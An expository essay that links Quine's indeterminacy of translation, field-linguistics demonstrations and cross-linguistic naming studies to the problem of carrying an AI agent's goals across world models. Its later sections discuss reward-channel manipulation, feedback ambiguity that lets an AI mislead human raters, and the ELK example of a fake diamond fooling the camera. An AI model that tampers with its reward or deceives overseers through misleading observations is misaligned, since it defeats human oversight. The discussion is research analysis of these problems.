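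The linguist Daniel Everett modelled his demonstrations on Pike's. He began learning Pirahã, an Amazonian language, in 1977, and says in an interview on LAist that he started by pointing to a stick. He has since demonstrated the method with speakers of Nepali and Hmong, speaking only Pirahã to them. According to Thomas, Everett does not systematically check his guesses with the speaker afterwards, so his recordings are weaker evidence than Pike's that the guesses were right.

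Pike departs somewhat from Quine's procedure by mostly collecting words that speakers volunteer. Quine had argued that volunteered remarks cannot show how "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit" overlap, but Pike's props help with this. He brings leaves of different sizes, preferably from the same plant, along with stones of several sizes and flowers of different colours. If he holds up a large leaf and then a small one, any part the two answers share is probably the word for a leaf. He is thus dividing sentences into words in the first half-hour. Quine expected this, and says that linguists begin to frame analytical hypotheses long before they finish with observation sentences.

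Quine's linguist would not have the speaker's check at the end. The check shows that Pike's translations agree with a bilingual's, which is good evidence that he has matched the Javanese for "That's a leaf" with the right English sentence. But it leaves open whether the Javanese term is true of leaves or of brief stages of leaves, because the same question arises about the speaker's English word "leaf".

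### When the guesses go wrong

Pike also reports several failures. He once held up a stick and the speaker replied, "That is something that you kill birds with." Answers like this delayed him for an hour. Another time he tried to elicit "He is walking" and got "He is a good man, isn't he?" In both cases the speaker misunderstood what Pike wanted to know, like Firth's hunter, who said no to "Gavagai?" because he could not shoot the rabbit.

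In another demonstration, a woman replied in Mandarin to Pike's greeting. She used her home language to name household things and a trade language to name things she used in the market. Pike thought he was hearing one language. The first three words made him think that it used pitch to distinguish words, and he was puzzled when the pattern disappeared. While he was describing the language's structure to the audience, his wife learned from the speaker that she had used three languages.

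More evidence could correct all these mistakes. If Pike had taken the answer about killing birds to mean "stick", he would have misused it the first time he applied it to a twig too thin to hurt a bird. Some other speakers of the woman's home language would not have understood her Mandarin. The errors therefore fit Quine's description of ordinary induction, but they also show how much a linguist assumes before asking the first question.

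It is less clear how often the method succeeds. Pike does not report what share of his guesses the speakers confirmed. Language Log's *Language learning in the field* includes an anonymous report of a demonstration in the 1980s in which Pike made very little progress in an hour. The language was Kinande, a Bantu language, and at the end he announced that he did not think it was Bantu. Most fieldworkers use a shared language when they have one. Everett estimates that learning the local language first adds six months to a project, and a twenty-minute stage demonstration cannot tell us much about what fieldworkers achieve in that time.

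### How quickly examples rule out rival meanings

Psychologists often credit Quine with the problem that a new word could have infinitely many meanings on any occasion. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, reply that this need not prevent anyone from learning the word. They also think Quine himself was mainly concerned with meanings that apply on exactly the same occasions.

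In their basic model, the learner thinks of some possible meanings each time the word occurs, and keeps only those that have come to mind every time. The true meaning always comes to mind, while every rival has some chance of not doing so. Suppose rival *i* comes to mind with probability *p*ᵢ, independently on each occasion. The expected number of rivals left after *t* occasions is then

*p*₁ᵗ + *p*₂ᵗ + *p*₃ᵗ + …

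This can work with infinitely many rivals. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the expected number of rivals left is infinite after one occasion, about 0.64 after two, about 0.08 after four, and less than 0.01 after seven. The learner only needs to find some meanings more plausible than others, and Blythe and colleagues show that even a very weak ranking can be enough. They also show that learning can succeed when the learner sometimes fails to think of the true meaning.

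The result does not hold if a rival comes to mind every time, because its probability is then 1, and 1ᵗ is 1 for any number of occasions. Someone who considers "rabbit stage" whenever he considers "rabbit" will never eliminate it by seeing more rabbits. The model therefore supports Quine's view that more examples can separate sentences that speakers would answer differently, but not terms that make no difference to the answers.

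### Colour words that do not match

Quine knew that colour words are "notoriously ill matched between remote languages", but he did not think that the lack of a short equivalent for "Red" made its translation indeterminate.

Vagueness is a separate difficulty, and Quine handles it by matching the vague cases too. A good translation of "Red" has roughly the same clear and borderline cases. The invented figures below give the percentage of speakers who say yes to each question about five tiles. "Ruk" and "Sel" come from two different foreign languages.

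| Tile | "Red?" | "Ruk?" | "Sel?" | "Red or orange?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scarlet | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Reddish orange | 55 | 60 | 98 | 97 |
| Orange | 5 | 8 | 96 | 95 |
| Orange-yellow | 0 | 0 | 40 | 35 |

"Ruk" matches "Red" even on the reddish-orange tile, where both communities are divided. "Sel" has no one-word English equivalent, but the linguist knows just as well what prompts a yes to it, and "Red or orange" is a good translation. If no English phrase fitted so well, the linguist could still describe the range of shades or show samples.

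The World Color Survey collected similar data from real people. Fieldworkers showed speakers of 110 unwritten languages 330 coloured chips, one at a time, and asked them to name each colour. The languages differed in how many colour words they had and in where the boundaries between colours fell. But in 2003 Paul Kay and Terry Regier showed that the centres of the named colours clustered across languages more than chance would predict. This suggests that an English-speaking linguist's first guess about a foreign colour word will often be roughly right, though the linguist will have to ask more questions to find the word's boundaries.

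### Naming smells, sounds and shapes

Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, compared how people name what they perceive through different senses. They studied 20 languages, three of them unrelated sign languages, and collected 44,091 descriptions from 313 people. Fieldworkers who knew the languages presented colours, shapes, sounds (except to deaf signers), textures, tastes and smells, and asked people to describe each one. The researchers kept the main part of each answer, so "light moss green" counted as "green".

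They then measured how far speakers of the same language agreed. If *N* people describe something, and *n*₁ of them give the first description, *n*₂ the second and so on, its "codability" is

D = [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

D is the chance that two people picked at random gave the same description. If ten people sniff a card and seven say "lemon", two say "orange" and one says "soap", then D = (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or about 0.49.

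Ranking the different kinds of stimuli by average codability gave 13 different orders across the 20 languages. Western writers since Aristotle have usually ranked sight first and smell at or near the bottom, and English came closest to that order. In Umpila, an Australian language, people agreed most about smells and least about shapes, while in Malay it was the other way round. Codability for smells averaged 0.31 in hunter-gatherer communities and 0.10 elsewhere. Communities that made patterned pottery agreed more about shapes.

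These figures do not measure how observational the sentences are. Majid and colleagues asked people what they would call a smell, whereas Quine's linguist asks whether they assent to a particular sentence. All ten people with the card might say yes to "Does it smell of lemon?", including the one who volunteered "soap". People can therefore agree completely in their verdicts even when codability is low, just as people who agree about a white rabbit may volunteer "Rabbit", "White" or "Animal".

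High codability does not show that words match across languages either. Every English speaker might call two chips "blue", while every speaker of another language uses one word for the light chip and another for the dark one. Both chips would score 1 in both languages, although the other language has no single word equivalent to "blue".

The study can still help a linguist decide where to begin. When most speakers volunteer the same word for a smell, the linguist quickly has a sentence to ask about, so smells would be a better starting point in Umpila than in Malay. The study also suggests that Quine generalised too quickly from English when he wrote that people typically describe a sensory quality by mentioning a public thing, as in "smells like rotten eggs". Majid and colleagues cite earlier work on the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula, who find smells as easy to express as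 things they see. The Jahai mostly use abstract words for smells, as English speakers do for colours. Such a word is consistent with Quine's account of observation sentences, because a child could learn it by sniffing things in the company of adults, much as an English-speaking child learns "Red".

### Sorting alike but naming differently

Barbara Malt and colleagues reported in 1999 that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese grouped household containers quite differently when naming them, even though they largely agreed about which containers were similar. People can therefore share the standards of similarity that Quine relied on and still use words that cover different sets of objects.

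Malt's result also suggests that the linguist's expectation of a short expression for any familiar kind of thing is less safe for containers than for rabbits. A linguist who expected every people with bottles to have a word for exactly the containers we call bottles would often be wrong. He might discover the mistake in his next few questions, for example if speakers also accept the word for a jar.

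A foreign word might cover tall jars, squat bottles and one kind of tin because of what local shops once sold in them. Its speakers could all agree at a glance on whether it applied, so as a one-word sentence it would be highly observational for them. An outsider who generalised from samples would keep making mistakes, because the containers have no obvious visible feature in common. Quine expected this kind of failure with "Bachelor", where speakers disagree. It could also happen where they agree, and the linguist would then have to learn the word's range nearly case by case.

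### Comparing words through the texts they occur in

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared many more words, but without showing speakers anything. They took 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from a collection of dictionary translations and used word embeddings trained on Wikipedia in each language. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words from similar contexts get similar lists.

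Thompson and colleagues give the example of the English "beautiful" and the French "beau". The words closest to "beautiful" include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. For "beau" and the French translations of those three words, the similarities are only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. Thompson and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours and calculated the correlation between the similarities in the two languages. They repeated the calculation starting from the other language and called the average of the two results the "alignment" of the two words.

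Words for numbers, times and close relatives had the highest alignments, between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. These scores are not as low as they seem, because English compared with itself, using two different collections of text, averaged only 0.53. Words for concrete things did not align better than words for abstract ones, though one might expect them to if languages simply labelled what everyone perceives. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, also used computer models of text, in 35 languages, but found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones.

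Neither result shows that "Feather" is harder to translate than "Sister". Two people from different countries could agree about every feather they ever saw, even if one country's encyclopedia discussed feathers in articles on hats and the other's in articles on hunting. Thompson and colleagues accept that texts leave out much of what people learn from dealing with things directly. They argue that their scores probably understate the differences between languages, since anything the texts miss could only add to those differences. This does not follow for differences in stimulus meaning. What people write about dogs depends on whether they keep them as pets or use them to herd reindeer, and this can lower the alignment even if everyone says yes to "Dog?" on the same occasions.

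Some of the words that align best are among the least observational. A stranger cannot tell by looking at a woman whether she is someone's sister, just as he cannot tell whether a man is a bachelor. Kinship words align because their connections with one another are much the same everywhere, so a mother's mother is a grandmother in any language that has the words. The linguist Edward Sapir used these connections in 1915 when he worked with Ishi, the last speaker of Southern Yana, who knew very little English. Thomas reports that Sapir laid out paper clips on a table as a family tree, with one colour for males and another for females, and obtained a set of kinship terms that seemed internally consistent.

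Alignment was also higher between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues allowed for geography and shared ancestry. They concluded that the meanings of common words vary with culture. Quine would probably have questioned the word "meanings". The same figures would result if "dog" meant the same everywhere and people only said different things about dogs, and he denied that any fact determines which description is correct.

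The study cannot test the indeterminacy of translation, because it takes the dictionary translations as given. Looking for a rival manual would require pairing the words differently and checking whether the new pairs fitted the texts as well as the old ones. Even a successful rival would fit only the texts, and might still translate "Dog" as "Feather", which a linguist could refute by pointing at a dog.

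### A direct test

None of these studies asked speakers of two languages for verdicts on the same sentences in the same range of scenes. An experiment could do this with a few hundred short films, some showing a rabbit clearly and others showing a rabbit only poorly glimpsed, a model rabbit, a hare or an empty field. After each film, speakers of the foreign language would answer "Gavagai?" and English speakers would answer "Rabbit?".

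The linguist would see the foreign speakers' answers to only twenty films, choose a translation, and use it to predict their answers to the rest. For each film, the experimenters would then compare the percentage of yes answers to the two sentences. Two halves of the English-speaking group would not agree perfectly, so the difference between them provides a standard. If the halves differ by 3 percentage points on average and the two languages by 4, "Rabbit" is about as good a translation as one could expect. If the languages differ by 20 points, the experimenters can check whether the difference comes from a few films, such as those in which a local fly reveals that a rabbit is there.

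Quine's account predicts that the linguist will do well with sentences on which the foreign speakers agree, and will improve after seeing more films. With a sentence like "Bachelor", he should do badly however many faces he sees. It would count against the account if linguists regularly failed to improve with the first kind of sentence too, as they might with the irregular container word. There would still be a fact about what prompts a yes, but linguists could not find it by the easy induction Quine described.

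A second team could work on the same language without contact with the first, and both could then translate the speakers' myths and theories. If the teams predicted every verdict equally well but translated the myths differently, Quine would have the kind of example he never produced, although a critic could still say that further evidence would favor one translation. If the teams agreed, he could answer that linguists with the same training tend to make the same guesses. That answer would be weaker if one team came from a very different linguistic tradition.

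## Two world models that make the same predictions

Two teams of linguists who predict every verdict equally well could still disagree about a people's myths. A similar problem arises when an agent, meaning any person, animal or machine that acts to achieve a goal, replaces one world model with another. A world model represents the possible states of the world, how actions change them, and what the agent would observe in each. If the agent's goal concerns the states of its old model, it is not obvious what the agent should aim for after adopting a new one.

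In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The entry *Ontological Crisis* on the online forum LessWrong extends the term to people. Its example is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their old aims no longer make sense.

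### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. The possible actions and observations stay the same when the agent changes models. His method has six steps:

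1. For each action *x*, write a table Tˣ of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Write another table, S, of the probability of each observation in each state. Do this for the old model (T₀ˣ and S₀) and the new one (T₁ˣ and S₁).
2. Pick a bridge φ, which gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. Pick a second bridge ψ in the opposite direction.
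3. Predict the effect of each action in the new model by a detour: use φ to turn the new state into old ones, apply the old model's table, and use ψ to turn the result back into new states. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Then do the same in the other direction.
4. Compare the observations that each model predicts with those that the other model predicts by way of the bridge.
5. Adjust φ and ψ until the total discrepancy is as small as possible.
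6. Give each new state the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

He measures discrepancy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(*i*) ln [P(*i*)/Q(*i*)]

This is zero if P and Q are the same and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. For a table, D is the sum over all starting states. The quantity to minimise is then

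Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁ψ)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two observation terms, which the sizes of the tables do not allow. The version above follows his explanation in words.) If U₀ is the old goal, which gives each old state *s* a value, the new goal gives each new state *t* the value

U₁(*t*) = Σₛ φ(*s* | *t*) U₀(*s*)

De Blanc wanted the bridge to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different labels, the bridge should match them exactly. If they are nearly isomorphic, the match should be nearly exact.

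### A corridor that is longer than expected

His worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc's program started from random bridges and improved them by small changes. It found several bridges that no small change could improve. The best of ten runs matched the locations as follows. The last column shows the result of applying the same bridge to a different goal, that of standing in the third of the four old locations.

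| New location | Matching old location | Value for "right end" | Value for "third location" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as de Blanc thought it should, but the bridge is only approximate. Suppose the agent moves right from the second of the five locations. The new model puts it in the third with certainty. On the detour through the old model, φ maps the new second location to the old second, the old model moves the agent to the old third, and ψ gives the new third location a probability of only 0.283, with most of the rest going to the fourth. This one prediction adds about 1.26 to the total discrepancy. No bridge could remove all such discrepancies, because the models make different predictions. An agent walking from the left end sees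 the right end after three steps in the old model and after four in the new one.

The example is also easy because the agent can see whether it has reached its goal. Any bridge that gets the observations right will map the right end of the old model to the right end of the new one. If the goal is instead to stand in the third location, the agent can't see directly whether it has succeeded. The bridge then gives new location 3 about half the value of new location 4, and nobody has a firm intuition about whether that is correct.

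De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it applies only to one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states vary continuously. He hoped only to start work on the problem.

The paper drew two comments on LessWrong, under *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One commenter thought that choosing and upgrading a world model raised so many hard philosophical questions that it was premature to look for specific algorithms. The other asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, and wondered whether this would make an agent behave erratically as it changed models.

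The divergence is asymmetric. If P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, D(P ‖ Q) is about 0.69, but D(Q ‖ P) is infinite. De Blanc uses each model's own table as P and the prediction made through the bridges as Q, and he doesn't say why he chose this measure. But swapping old with new and φ with ψ leaves his total unchanged, so the asymmetry doesn't favour either model. The first objection is harder to answer, and it applies even when the two models agree perfectly.

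### When a bridge matches every prediction

Let A be the old model and B the new one. A bridge φ from B to A is prediction-matching if, for every state *t* of B, every sequence of available actions *a* and every sequence of observations *o*,

p_B(*o* | *t*, *a*) = Σₛ φ(*s* | *t*) p_A(*o* | *s*, *a*)

where p_B(*o* | *t*, *a*) is the probability, according to B, of observing *o* when the world starts in *t* and the agent does *a*. In a one-to-one bridge, each state of B corresponds to exactly one state of A, and the two states must give every observation the same probability whatever the agent does. If the bridge also turns B's starting probabilities into A's, the two models as wholes make the same predictions, much like two physical theories with the same empirical content.

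Some goals need no bridge. Suppose that the agent's goal gives a value G(*o*, *a*) to each sequence of observations and actions. The expected value of carrying out the actions *a* is

Σₒ p(*o* | *a*) G(*o*, *a*)

Both models give the same p(*o* | *a*), so they give every plan the same expected value. This holds even if the agent chooses its actions as it goes, since its choices can depend only on what it has already observed. A goal defined on observations therefore carries over from one model to the other in exactly one way.

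De Blanc knew that one could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its inputs. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, always tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The reward is only a stand-in for that, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it.

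A goal about observations can also fail without any tampering, which is another reason to want goals about hidden states. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent learned a model of a short hallway by acting at random. ("POMDP" is the usual name for a model of the kind de Blanc uses, with rewards added.) The experimenters wanted the agent to go to the middle of the hallway, where its observations were ambiguous. In one version, they rewarded the observations typical of the middle. But an agent that had no idea where it was could expect the same mixture of observations, so its planner rated going back to a random starting position as highly as staying in the middle, and the agent kept going back needlessly. When they rewarded the hidden state instead, the agent behaved correctly once it had learned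 the hallway well enough.

### Two closed boxes

An agent has a model, A, in which two closed boxes each hold 0 or 1. The four possible contents, 00, 01, 10 and 11 (box one first), are equally likely. The agent can observe only whether the two boxes hold the same number.

It then adopts model B, which makes no reference to boxes and has four equally likely states called 1, 2, 3 and 4. It observes "same" in states 1 and 2 and "different" in states 3 and 4.

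There are 24 ways to pair the states of B with those of A one to one. A prediction-matching bridge has to pair states 1 and 2 with 00 and 11, and states 3 and 4 with 01 and 10. It can do each in two ways, which leaves four bridges:

| State of B | Observation | Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 | Bridge 3 | Bridge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | 00 | 00 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | same | 11 | 11 | 00 | 00 |
| 3 | different | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
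| 4 | different | 10 | 01 | 10 | 01 |

Suppose that the agent's goal in model A was for box one to hold 1. The states 10 and 11 are then worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The value of each state of B depends on the bridge:

| State of B | Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 | Bridge 3 | Bridge 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
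| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Every state is worth 1 under two bridges and 0 under the other two. If the agent weights the four bridges equally, each state is worth one half, and the goal no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer one state to another.

If the goal is for the contents of the boxes to differ, states 1 and 2 are worth 0 and states 3 and 4 are worth 1 under all four bridges. This goal is about the contents, but it depends only on the part of them that the agent can observe.

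Going from A to B by one prediction-matching, one-to-one bridge and back by another may rearrange the states of A, for example by exchanging 00 with 11, but it never changes a prediction. If none of these rearrangements changes the value a goal gives to any state, the goal carries over in the same way under every such bridge. Exchanging 00 with 11 doesn't affect a goal that depends only on whether the contents differ, but it does affect a goal that depends on what box one holds.

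### What further actions settle

Now suppose that the agent can press a switch as well as observe. The switch flips the contents of both boxes in model A, and swaps state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4 in model B. Flipping both boxes turns 00 into 11 and 01 into 10, so pressing the switch never changes whether the agent observes "same" or "different". Each of the four bridges maps the swap to the flip, so the switch rules out none of them.

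De Blanc's method cannot choose between them either. Each of the four has a total discrepancy of zero, the lowest possible, so the one his program finds would depend on its random starting point. Any other measure of discrepancy that is zero for a perfect match would leave the same tie. Another possible bridge sends states 1 and 2 with equal probability to 00 or 11, and states 3 and 4 likewise to 01 or 10. It also matches every prediction, but its discrepancy on de Blanc's measure is about 5.5 because it does not preserve which state the switch leads to.

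Two of de Blanc's conditions conflict in this example. Models A and B have the same structure, so he requires the bridge to match them exactly, and only the four one-to-one bridges do that. But he also requires the structure alone to determine the bridge, and nothing in the structure distinguishes the four. The only bridge that does not favour one of the four over the others assigns equal probabilities, which is not an exact match. A rule for choosing a bridge therefore has to drop one of the conditions or use something besides the models' structure. This supports the LessWrong commenter who thought that an algorithm was premature.

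The choice of bridge can affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent has two buttons, and in model B the left one puts the world in state 1 and the right one puts it in state 2. The agent will observe "same" whichever it presses. If it wants box one to hold 1, it should press the right button under bridges 1 and 2, and the left button under bridges 3 and 4.

Suppose model A already included the buttons, with the left one putting 0 in both boxes and the right one putting 1 in both. De Blanc's method would then pair state 1 with 00, because it compares the models' predictions about how hidden states will change as well as what the agent will observe. But if the buttons in model A did the reverse, the model would predict the same observations, and the method would pair state 1 with 11. The method preserves what the old model implied about the boxes, even if the agent never had evidence for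 it.

Opening a box is different because it gives the agent something new to observe. Suppose model B predicts that opening box one will reveal 0 in states 1 and 3, and 1 in states 2 and 4. Only bridge 1 agrees with model A about this. By opening box one, the agent also learns what is in box two, since it can already tell whether the contents are the same. Weighing the two boxes together is an intermediate case. If a box that holds 1 is heavier, the agent can distinguish 00 from 11 but not 01 from 10.

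| What the agent can do | Bridges left | Average value of states 1, 2, 3 and 4 if box one should hold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the contents match | 4 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| See this and press the switch | 4 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| See this and weigh both boxes together | 2 | 0, 1, ½, ½ |
| See this and open box one | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The agent does not have to open the box, because a prediction-matching bridge must preserve what the agent would observe after each available action, including those it never takes, just as a stimulus meaning includes stimulations that never occur. But model B has to predict what the agent would find in each state. If it makes no such prediction, or if opening the box is impossible, all four bridges remain. So whether "box one holds 1" has a definite counterpart in model B depends on what the agent can do and observe, as well as on the two models' states.

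### Hidden states that change differently

Shaw and colleagues constructed two three-state models, A and B, that make the same predictions although their hidden states change in different ways. The models differ only in how they label their states. The action "sense" shows 1 in the first state and 0 in the other two, and leaves the state unchanged. "Reset" moves the world to the first state and shows 1 only if the world was already there. "Float" always shows 0 and moves the world at random.

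They give the probabilities for "float" in one model and a rule for transforming it into the other. With L, M and R as the states of the first model and X, Y and Z as those of the second, the rule gives:

| First model: floating from | to L | to M | to R | Second model: floating from | to X | to Y | to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40% | 50% | 10% | X | 40% | 7.4% | 52.6% |
| M | 50% | 10% | 40% | Y | 0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
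| R | 0% | 50% | 50% | Z | 47.5% | 39.9% | 12.6% |

Under either model, an agent that resets, floats twice and then senses has a 41 per cent chance of seeing 1. Shaw and colleagues prove that the two models make the same predictions for every sequence of actions, so the agent can't work out which model is correct from a single record of actions and observations, however long. They conclude that an agent can still plan for goals about observations, but that the ambiguity prevents anyone from setting a goal on a particular hidden state.

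Whether it does depends on where the goal comes from. If the agent already has the goal of being in M, exactly one bridge from the second model to the first preserves the predictions. It maps X to L, Y to R, and Z to M with a probability of 95 per cent and to R with a probability of 5 per cent. The goal therefore has a value of 0 in X and Y, and 0.95 in Z. After a reset and one float, the first model gives the goal an expected value of 0.5. The second gives the same value, because the agent is in Z with a probability of 52.6 per cent, and 52.6 per cent of 0.95 is 0.5. The goal carries over to the second model even though no state in that model corresponds exactly to M.

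No such correspondence exists in the other direction. From M, floating once leads back to the first state half the time. In the second model, floating from any state other than X leads there at most 47.5 per cent of the time, so no mixture of Y and Z behaves like M. The models still agree about every record because the agent can never become certain that it is in M.

A designer who has no earlier model to start from, and must pick out a state in whatever model the agent learns, faces the more serious difficulty. If the agent could equally well have learned either model, "put the world in Z" may not pick out anything real. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* that even under conditions that let an agent recover the right model from its data, it recovers the hidden states only up to a relabelling. A designer whose goal uses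 the original labels has to match them to the learned states separately.

### Teaching the goal by feedback

Having the agent infer the goal from a person's ratings of outcomes, instead of using a bridge, leads to the same problem with the two boxes if the person sees only what the agent sees. Suppose she wants box one to hold 1 and rates each outcome by how likely she thinks this is. She gives 0.5 to both "same" and "different". Her ratings fit wanting box one to hold 1 and wanting box two to hold 1 equally well, and they also fit having no preference.

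*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. It examines when judgements by people who have seen only observations determine the return function, which gives a value to each sequence of hidden states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls what these judgements leave undetermined the "ambiguity", and points out that it does not depend on what the person actually wants. In the case of the boxes, one can add any amount to the value of 00 and subtract the same amount from the value of 11 without changing any ratings, and one can do the same with 01 and 10.

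According to *When Your AIs Deceive You*, this kind of ambiguity is usual when the hidden states completely determine the observations, but noise in the observations can remove it under suitable assumptions. For example, a faint light might come on 60 per cent of the time when the contents are 11 and 40 per cent of the time when they are 00. A person who sees "same" with the light on thinks it 60 per cent likely that box one holds 1, and rates the outcome 0.6. With the light off, she rates it 0.4. The only values that fit both ratings are 1 for 11 and 0 for 00. But the agent can work this out only if it knows how her beliefs depend on the light. If it wrongly assumed that she took the light as a sign of 00, it would infer 0 for 11 and 1 for 00.

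## How far the comparison with translation holds

Quine's linguist can match every observation sentence of a language and still have a choice of translations for "Neutrinos lack mass". An agent can likewise match every prediction of its old world model and still have a choice about which states of the new one satisfy its goal. As an argument, the comparison runs:

1. Two world models that make the same predictions are like two languages whose observation sentences match in stimulus meaning.
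2. Hidden variables are like theoretical sentences, since neither have observable consequences except in combination with others of their kind.
3. Matching observation sentences leaves the translation of most theoretical sentences open, so matching predictions should leave open how hidden variables carry over.
4. Many goals concern hidden variables.
5. Matching predictions therefore leaves open what those goals require in the new model.

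Several recent works draw part of this comparison. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use "Gavagai" to argue that an AI system's fluent English does not show that it means what we mean by our words. They think people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to snow in the background. This problem is milder than Quine's, because a single picture of a wolf on grass would expose it.

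Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, restates the indeterminacy of translation as a problem about inference. Two people who receive the same observations may form different ideas of what there is to estimate, and the observations do not determine which is right. The two people may also predict different things, since one watches a public dispute for safety risks and the other for injustice.

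*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) comes closest to the argument. It starts with two agents who agree on all predictions about some observable quantities but explain those quantities with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell credit Quine with making this problem well known, citing his 1975 paper on empirically equivalent theories, not the rabbit example. None of these works states the whole argument. The step about goals comes from de Blanc, who does not mention Quine.

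### What matched predictions include

A stimulus meaning belongs to one sentence, whereas a world model assigns probabilities to combinations of observations. Suppose two models both give a 50 per cent chance that a weather station in a valley will report rain tomorrow, and a 50 per cent chance that a station on a nearby hill will. In the first model the two reports have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, and in the second they are independent. The models match on each report separately, but the first gives a 45 per cent chance that both stations will report rain, and the second gives 25 per cent.

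Matching predictions is therefore more demanding than matching observation sentences one at a time. A better counterpart in Quine is the empirical content of a theory, which includes sentences such as "Whenever it rains in the valley, it rains on the hill". But empirical content is still coarser than a set of probabilities. Both weather models allow exceptions, so neither implies that sentence, and Quine's criterion would not distinguish them.

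This weakens the third premise, because patterns among observations are evidence about hidden variables. Knowing that the stations' rain reports agree nine times in ten gives someone a reason to suppose that the reports have a common cause, which knowing only how often each station reports rain does not. The argument needs cases in which hidden variables remain undetermined after the agent has used all such patterns. The two closed boxes are one such case, but they do not show how common these cases are.

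### The diamond and the deceived camera

The fourth premise is easiest to support with a case in which everyone agrees about what a camera will show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they would rate highest.

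Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a robber swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner and the system would agree that the video will show a diamond on its pedestal, but the owner would still lose the diamond. A counterfeit rabbit does little harm to a translator because it fools both speakers alike, but the fake diamond matters because the owner wants the diamond itself and not a view of it.

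Christiano and colleagues think that the predictor must in some sense represent the theft, or it could not predict so accurately what the camera shows afterwards. They want to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One is the "direct translator", which works out where the diamond is from the predictor's own variables, and the other is the "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video.

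| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator: "Still there?" | Human simulator: "Still there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | no | yes |

They differ only in the last row, and people cannot give the right answer there because the fake fools them. If people mislabel any of the training cases, the human simulator will fit the data better, since it copies their mistakes.

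The direct translator maps the predictor's world model to the owner's. The owner's model might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports which of the owner's values they fall under. The human simulator uses only the video out of everything the predictor represents.

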